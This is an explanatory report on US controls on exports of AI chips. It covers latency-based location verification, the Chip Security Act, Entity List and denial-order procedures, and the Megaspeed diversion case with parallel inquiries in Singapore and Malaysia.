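Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A cautious checker would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second, because radio and satellite signals travel faster than signals in fibre. The limits then become 300 kilometres and about 17 milliseconds. Either way, a chip in Shenzhen cannot reply fast enough to appear to be in Johor, and relaying the messages through a computer in Johor would only make the reply slower.

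The method is much better at confirming that a chip is in the right place than at finding one that is not. A slow reply may mean that the chip is in China, or just that the network is busy. A chip that never replies may be in Shenzhen, in a warehouse, or in a data centre that keeps its machines off the internet. The method is also less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a computer there would not show which country the chip was in.

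The check also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted it from a chip could install it on a computer in Johor, which would respond to the check while the chip ran in Shenzhen. That would probably be difficult and expensive, but smugglers who deal in servers worth $300,000 each can put some money and effort into it.

Even perfect location verification does not identify the customer. A chip in Johor that a Beijing company rents over the internet would pass every location test, although the rental may now need a US licence. Location verification is useful against smuggling, but it does not help BIS apply its rule on data centres.

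Nvidia has built part of such a system. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its messages to Nvidia's servers. Installation is optional, so the software can help honest data centre operators reassure suppliers, but smugglers can leave it out. Chip tracking has also drawn scrutiny in China, where regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain whether its H20 chips had tracking features or hidden "backdoors". Nvidia said they had none.

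### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have a means of location verification before export, starting within 180 days of passage. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere other than its licensed location or that someone had tampered with it.

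In early December 2026 it was still waiting to pass as part of the annual defence bill.

If the bill passes, the main benefit for prosecutors may be that more of the evidence would be in the US. A manufacturer in California could hold a signed record that a particular chip was in Johor in March and stopped responding in April. Prosecutors could subpoena that record without asking Malaysia for help. The record would not prove who moved the chip, but prosecutors could use it to identify which customer to investigate and roughly when the chip disappeared.

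The requirement would not by itself cover chips already abroad, including the hundreds of thousands that companies have installed in Southeast Asia and elsewhere since 2022. Nvidia could add the check to many of them through a software update, since its chips from the H100 onwards can already sign messages with a built-in key. But operators would have to install the update, and those with something to hide would have the least reason to.

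## US blacklisting of foreign firms, and the Megaspeed case

The US government can cut a foreign company off from American technology without a trial, an extradition request or another government's help. It has done this to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor in Singapore, Malaysia or the United States was known to have charged Megaspeed with a crime.

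### The Entity List

A committee of officials from Commerce, which chairs it, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). A majority can add a company, but only a unanimous vote can remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. The company need not have broken any law. American courts use much the same wording for the suspicion a police officer needs to stop someone in the street.

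Companies normally learn of their listing when it is published. They can ask the committee to remove them, but they cannot appeal to a higher official, and courts have given listed companies little help, as the Chinese textile company Changji Esquel found. BIS does sometimes remove companies. In November 2025 it removed one Chinese company and six aliases of another after they promised to improve their compliance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export restrictions lifted for chinese entities*.

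A listing hurts a foreign firm because its suppliers then need a licence to ship it the items covered, often everything subject to the EAR, and BIS usually refuses. Mondaq's *BIS Rule Significantly Expands Reach Of Entity List Export Controls* explains that BIS enforces the list by strict liability, so a supplier that ships to a listed company by mistake is still in breach. The supplier's knowledge affects only the size of the penalty.

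### Denial orders and fines

The Entity List mainly restricts what others may send to a company. A denial order also bars the company itself from buying, selling or shipping anything subject to the EAR.

A senior BIS official can issue a temporary denial order without warning the company if BIS shows the order is needed to prevent an "imminent violation". The order lasts up to 180 days, or a year if BIS shows a pattern of violations, and the official can renew it. BIS has kept one in force against the Iranian airline Mahan Air since 2008. A company can appeal an order to an administrative law judge, who works for the executive branch, but the head of BIS makes the agency's final decision. After a criminal conviction for export offences, BIS can deny export privileges for up to ten years without proving the conduct again.

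In April 2018 BIS activated a denial order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because the company had lied about disciplining staff after an earlier sanctions case. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main business had stopped. It agreed to pay $1 billion and replace its board to get the order lifted.

Civil fines require more proof than blacklisting does. BIS must show that a violation more likely than not took place, and the company can contest the case before an administrative law judge and then in federal court. The maximum fine per violation is the greater of about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, so it is $600,000 for a $300,000 server. Foreign courts will not collect the money, but BIS can make payment a condition of future licences, though that matters little to a trader who can close one firm and open another.

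### When suppliers refuse to sell

Suppliers can cut off a customer faster than BIS can, because they can act on suspicion alone. The customer can only sue for breach of contract, and the contract usually lets the supplier refuse on export control grounds. In February 2025, Dell stopped all sales and support to Aperia, the Singapore group whose executives face fraud charges, because of "unauthorized diversion concerns", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*.

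Nvidia's refusal to supply a firm matters more than any other company's, because its chips are hard to replace. But most of them reach data centres through server makers and distributors, which must also refuse for the cutoff to work. The New York Times found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*.

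### The Affiliates Rule did not return in November 2026

Before September 2025, a listing did not automatically cover a company's separately incorporated subsidiaries, so suppliers could generally sell to a blacklisted company's new subsidiary until BIS listed it too. On 29 September 2025, the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties. Their stakes are added together, so two listed companies holding 30% and 20% are enough, as The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. The rule exempts US companies, and control without ownership does not trigger it.

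BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025 for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason, but the new date matches the end of the extended truce, under which Beijing suspended its restrictions on rare earths. The rule's text is still in place, and the rule will apply again unless BIS acts.

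Swiftdata, a Singapore holding company, owns all of Megaspeed. With the rule in force, listing Swiftdata alone would have covered Megaspeed and any foreign subsidiaries it owned by half or more. The suspension meant that BIS had to name each company, and a subsidiary founded later would not be on the list. A supplier who knew that the new subsidiary was buying for Megaspeed would still need a licence, but BIS would have to show that Megaspeed was a party to the deal.

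### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road International, a spin-off of a Chinese game developer, and took its present name in March 2023. CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026) reports that Megaspeed's chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, is the only shareholder of Swiftdata. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, is a former chief executive of Megaspeed. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, making the group Southeast Asia's largest buyer.

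Whether those purchases were legal depends partly on who really owned Megaspeed. On paper, its parent is Singaporean, so until 19 November 2026 it could generally receive chips in Malaysia without a licence. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing Reuters, reported that US investigators had looked into its ownership. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent behind Swiftdata, sellers would have needed a licence even for chips that never left Malaysia.

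The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. The New York Times reported that this followed an official's visit to one of Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia, where Nvidia hardware was still in its packaging. Unopened hardware is a warning sign because companies do not usually leave expensive chips idle, but storing it broke no Malaysian law. It would have broken US law only if Megaspeed knew of a past or planned violation.

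### Singapore's inquiry, from February 2025

Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. As in the Aperia case, they suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers. Singapore has charged other companies, but not Megaspeed.

The companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore.

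Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed for four months before it learned that the United States was investigating the company too. According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, it found out on 24 June 2025, when BIS carried out a voluntary inspection of Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. Police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport because she did not live in Singapore.

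Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list that month. In May, Commerce had asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

### The Supermicro records

Singapore's police could read the buyers' declarations but needed records from elsewhere to prove them false. The American server maker Supermicro was one obvious source, because a supplier normally keeps the customer's statement about the end user and the serial number of each server. Police could compare those serial numbers with the ones on machines in Malaysia, or on any that turned up in China.

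The ministry says Supermicro gave only limited cooperation. Singaporean officials raised this with the US authorities on 7 July 2025, and since September 2025 police have repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help. The ministry said that as of 12 November 2026, Singapore had received little information or assistance.

The United States has not publicly explained this in detail. It was building its own case over servers from the same company, Supermicro, and charged three people linked to the company in March 2026. Prosecutors often avoid sharing evidence before a trial, and American law keeps grand jury material secret. But a judge can let prosecutors share that material with a foreign criminal investigation, so grand jury secrecy is at most part of the explanation.

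Singapore could have used its courts to order a local company to produce its files, but it could not compel the production of records in California. This was awkward for the US government, which wanted other countries to act against diversion but did not provide the evidence Singapore said it needed.

### The finding on Alice Huang, February 2026

In February 2026, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, police concluded there was insufficient evidence to establish that Alice Huang had committed any offence over the declarations. However, they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport on 26 February and barred her from re-entering Singapore.

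Singapore's High Court held in 2015 that a stern warning only expresses the authorities' opinion that someone has committed an offence, so it is not a conviction. The conclusion about the declarations covers only one person and what police could prove with the records they had, and it does not clear Megaspeed. Police are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

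US officials also suspect that Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Attorney General Todd Blanche said American investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to a CNN report cited in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The espionage question has little bearing on whether anyone broke export law.

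### Shipments after Nvidia's refusal

The New York Times reported that, despite Nvidia's voluntary block, hardware worth more than $800 million reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. Shipping records listed most of it as containing Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. Nvidia said the block remained in place but did not explain the shipments.

The block may have covered Megaspeed but not its subsidiaries. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, raised that question. Alternatively, distributors may have sold stock they already had. Either way, the shipments did not need a US licence if Megaspeed's ownership was what it appeared to be, so Nvidia's own list was probably the main obstacle.

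Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and the affair is relevant to the inquiry. A month after Nvidia blocked Megaspeed, his schedule for a trip to Beijing included a dinner with Megaspeed executives, though it is unclear whether he attended. He told House lawmakers that he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang confidential information. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case. None of this shows that Jensen Huang knew of any diversion.

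### The allegation of 240,000 chips

The largest claim comes from the technology publication The Information. It reported in November 2026 that at least 240,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and H200s and worth about $7.5 billion in total, had gone to China since 2023 through a group of companies connected to Alice Huang. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* divides the estimate into about $4.6 billion through Megaspeed, $2 billion through its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, and the rest through a Shanghai company. Reuters could not verify the reports of smuggling.

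The price is plausible:

$7,500,000,000 ÷ 240,000 = $31,250 per chip

That is close to the price of an H100 bought as part of a server. But the $4.6 billion matches Bloomberg's estimate of everything Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported by November 2025. If The Information's total is based on imports, as Mint's account suggests, it may count a lot of hardware still running in Malaysia as diverted. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed engineers were working with Blackwell chips in a data centre there in late 2025.

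Inspectors could test much of the claim, since a company that still had the chips could show them. In eight-chip servers, 240,000 H100s would fill 30,000 machines and draw more than 300 megawatts, over a fifth of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, but as of mid-November Megaspeed had not disclosed how many it owned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

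HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* reports that internal documents seen by Reuters list $13.3 billion of Megaspeed contracts for Nvidia hardware but do not show any of it reaching China. That is nearly three times Bloomberg's import estimate, so many of the contracts may never have led to deliveries.

The best public evidence of diversion comes from Shanghai. Bloomberg traced 22 Dell servers with H800 chips, originally sold to Aperia, to a Chinese company founded by Alice Huang. It also found a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, identified by its serial number, in a data centre linked to her. Nobody has established how the rack got there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The rack's manufacturer, Gigabyte, declined to say who bought it.

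The Blackwell rack is the stronger evidence, because sending one to China has always required a US licence. The H800 was designed for China and was legal to sell there until October 2023, so shipping the Dell servers there broke the US chip rule only if it happened after that. Neither find shows that Megaspeed itself shipped anything to China.

### Malaysia's inquiry

On 13 November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, said it was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix had re-exported any of its chips and, if so, whether lawfully. Speedmatrix rents space in Malaysian data centres and needed no permit to import the chips. MITI added that it "has never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that the ministry's visits to data centres were routine, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Prime Minister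 Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country.

That statement is weak evidence, since Malaysia has kept no register of these chips. The alleged diversion began in 2023, but Malaysia's permit rule dates from July 2025 and cannot apply to earlier shipments. For those, prosecutors would have to use the older control on fast computers, which probably covers eight-chip H100 servers, or bring charges over a false customs declaration.

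### The US criminal investigation and the blacklisting

The Commerce and Justice departments described their investigation in a joint statement on 17 November 2026 but announced no charges. Justice had taken the lead in the criminal case after the June 2025 inspection.

Critics asked why Commerce had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted this for months but that "Commerce has the pen". Under the rules, a majority of the committee that decides on listings could have outvoted Commerce. Bessent's remark suggests that in practice little happens until Commerce, which chairs the committee and publishes the listings, agrees to act.

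On 23 November BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies, citing the risk that they would divert advanced computing technology to unauthorised users. The others in Singapore were Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The Straits Times names three in Malaysia (Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International) and one in Thailand (Megaspeed (Thailand)). Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial.

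Megaspeed had said a week earlier that its business was lawful and complied with US export controls, and that Alice Huang had left in August 2025. Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said it would seek "all legal avenues", according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

The Megaspeed listing covers Taiwanese-made AI chips and servers, because the advanced computing rule already makes them subject to the EAR. McGuire argued that the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's ability to buy Nvidia chips, because BIS had left out footnote 4, which extends US rules to more foreign-made goods. The Tom's Hardware article *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* contradicts him, and its reading of the rules is better. McGuire is right that the omission leaves a gap, but the gap concerns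 weaker chips and other foreign-made equipment.

The listing does not require Megaspeed to switch off servers it obtained lawfully, although American spare parts will be harder to get. Malaysia's response may have done more immediate damage. The day after the listing, its trade ministry, MITI, said it would advise data centre operators not to provide the seven companies with space, infrastructure or services. Malaysia does not enforce foreign export controls, but BIS had just threatened countries that tolerate evasion, and MITI can give such advice even if the companies have broken no Malaysian law.

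### Which law covered which conduct

Much of the confusion over the case comes from treating several kinds of conduct as one offence. The table shows which country's law could apply to each.

| Alleged or possible conduct | Singapore | Malaysia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying in Singapore to a supplier about the end user | Fraud | Not covered | Evidence of a plan to divert, and possibly an offence |
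| Sending AI servers from Malaysia to China | Not covered | Permit rule since July 2025, with disputed scope | Licence needed |
| Supplying chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company's subsidiary | Not covered | Not covered | Licence needed since November 2023 |
| Renting computing power in Malaysia to a Chinese company | Not covered | Not covered | Licence needed above a threshold since 19 November 2026 |

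Megaspeed's dealings with Apex fall between the last two rows. According to the documents seen by Reuters, Apex paid a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another entry records an order for 440 Blackwell systems for $1.52 billion. Both were amendments to an agreement to supply computing power. If Apex only rented the systems, US rules generally allowed it at the time. If it was buying them, the sellers needed a licence, because Apex's parent is in China.

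The Apex contracts would be a good test of BIS's disputed claim that a chip is "for" a Chinese company that paid for it, because a deposit of about $3.4 million per system looks a lot like payment. Apex also lent Speedmatrix money in 2024, secured against the whole Malaysian business. If Apex took over the servers to recover the loan, that would be an in-country transfer requiring a US licence.

The new rule would make the rentals easier to judge. At about $3.4 million each, the systems were probably racks of 72 chips, and five such racks exceed the threshold.

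### Whether blacklisting works

The case of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, suggests that blacklisted groups can often get around the restrictions. The United States listed Inspur in 2023 and added several of its subsidiaries in March 2025. Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker whose parent is one-third owned by Inspur, still sold 32 racks with about 2,300 Blackwell chips to an Indonesian telecoms company for around $100 million. The Indonesian company had already found a customer for them, a Shanghai AI start-up. PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*, which reports the Wall Street Journal's findings, describes the racks as delivered to China. But lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement complied with US rules, which makes sense only if the chips stayed in Indonesia and the start-up used them remotely.

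The Affiliates Rule would not have stopped Aivres, because Aivres is an American company and its listed owner holds only one-third of it, less than the half the rule requires. The rule would catch subsidiaries of groups that don't plan ahead, but other groups can avoid it by keeping the listed owner's share at 49%.

A blacklisted small trader is easy to replace. Registering a company in Singapore costs about S$315, and prosecutors in Taiwan say a little-known trader got onto Nvidia's whitelist within months and obtained 130 servers. A successor to Megaspeed would need data centre space, Nvidia's trust and billions of dollars in credit, which are much harder to get. Blacklisting is therefore likely to be more effective against large operators than against the small traders who appear in most smuggling cases. The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries also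 makes replacement harder, since a new company there would have to apply to BIS before receiving its first server.

The US blacklist is a weak deterrent because companies are added late, and only when trade diplomacy allows it. BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 and listed it 17 months later. Most of the hardware had arrived by then, including the $800 million or more that came after the inspection. Before adding Megaspeed, Commerce had added nobody to the list since October 2025, and it had held off adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory chip maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

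There is better evidence that suppliers are deterred. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani et al., 2024) found that once the United States restricted an American supplier's Chinese customer, the supplier became more likely to drop other Chinese customers, including unrestricted ones. Firms in the chip trade have acted similarly. Bridge Data Centres, a Malaysian operator, ended its dealings with Megaspeed in April 2026, months before the listing, and Nvidia says it recently formed an export control committee.

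The evidence that US enforcement deters the buyers themselves is weak. The Commerce Department says that monetary penalties have risen 18-fold compared with the Biden administration, but it gave no underlying figures, and one or two large settlements can produce an increase like that. Smuggling has also continued despite years of blacklisting.

### Punishment without trial

China has accused the United States of abusing its lists to suppress Chinese companies, as Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China* reported in 2025. The complaint serves Beijing's interests, but it is partly fair, because a listing can ruin a company on suspicion alone and the company may never see the evidence. Singapore police found too little evidence to meet the criminal standard of proof and charge Alice Huang, but a committee in Washington blacklisted the company she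 had run under a much lower standard.

The two decisions are compatible because Singapore was deciding whether a court could convict one person of lying, while the US committee was deciding whether it was too risky to keep supplying seven companies. No company has a right to buy American technology, and waiting for a conviction would mean supplying a suspected smuggler for years. A trial might never happen, because the people involved can stay out of the United States.

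That defence is strongest for a short emergency measure, but the Entity List has no time limit. It is also weaker where the government need not show its evidence to a judge. In 2021 a federal judge stopped the Defense Department from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. Part of the department's evidence was an award Xiaomi's founder had received from the Chinese state. Xiaomi could win because ordinary administrative law applied to the Defense Department's list, but Congress has exempted the Entity List from most of that law.

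European law sets a stricter standard for governments. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case brought by the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi, that authorities who put someone on a sanctions list must support at least one of their reasons with evidence. BIS could adopt a similar rule and still act quickly if it listed a company at once and gave it a summary of the evidence within a few months. Alibaba would then know whether BIS objects to Apex's loan, its rentals or a shipment of chips.
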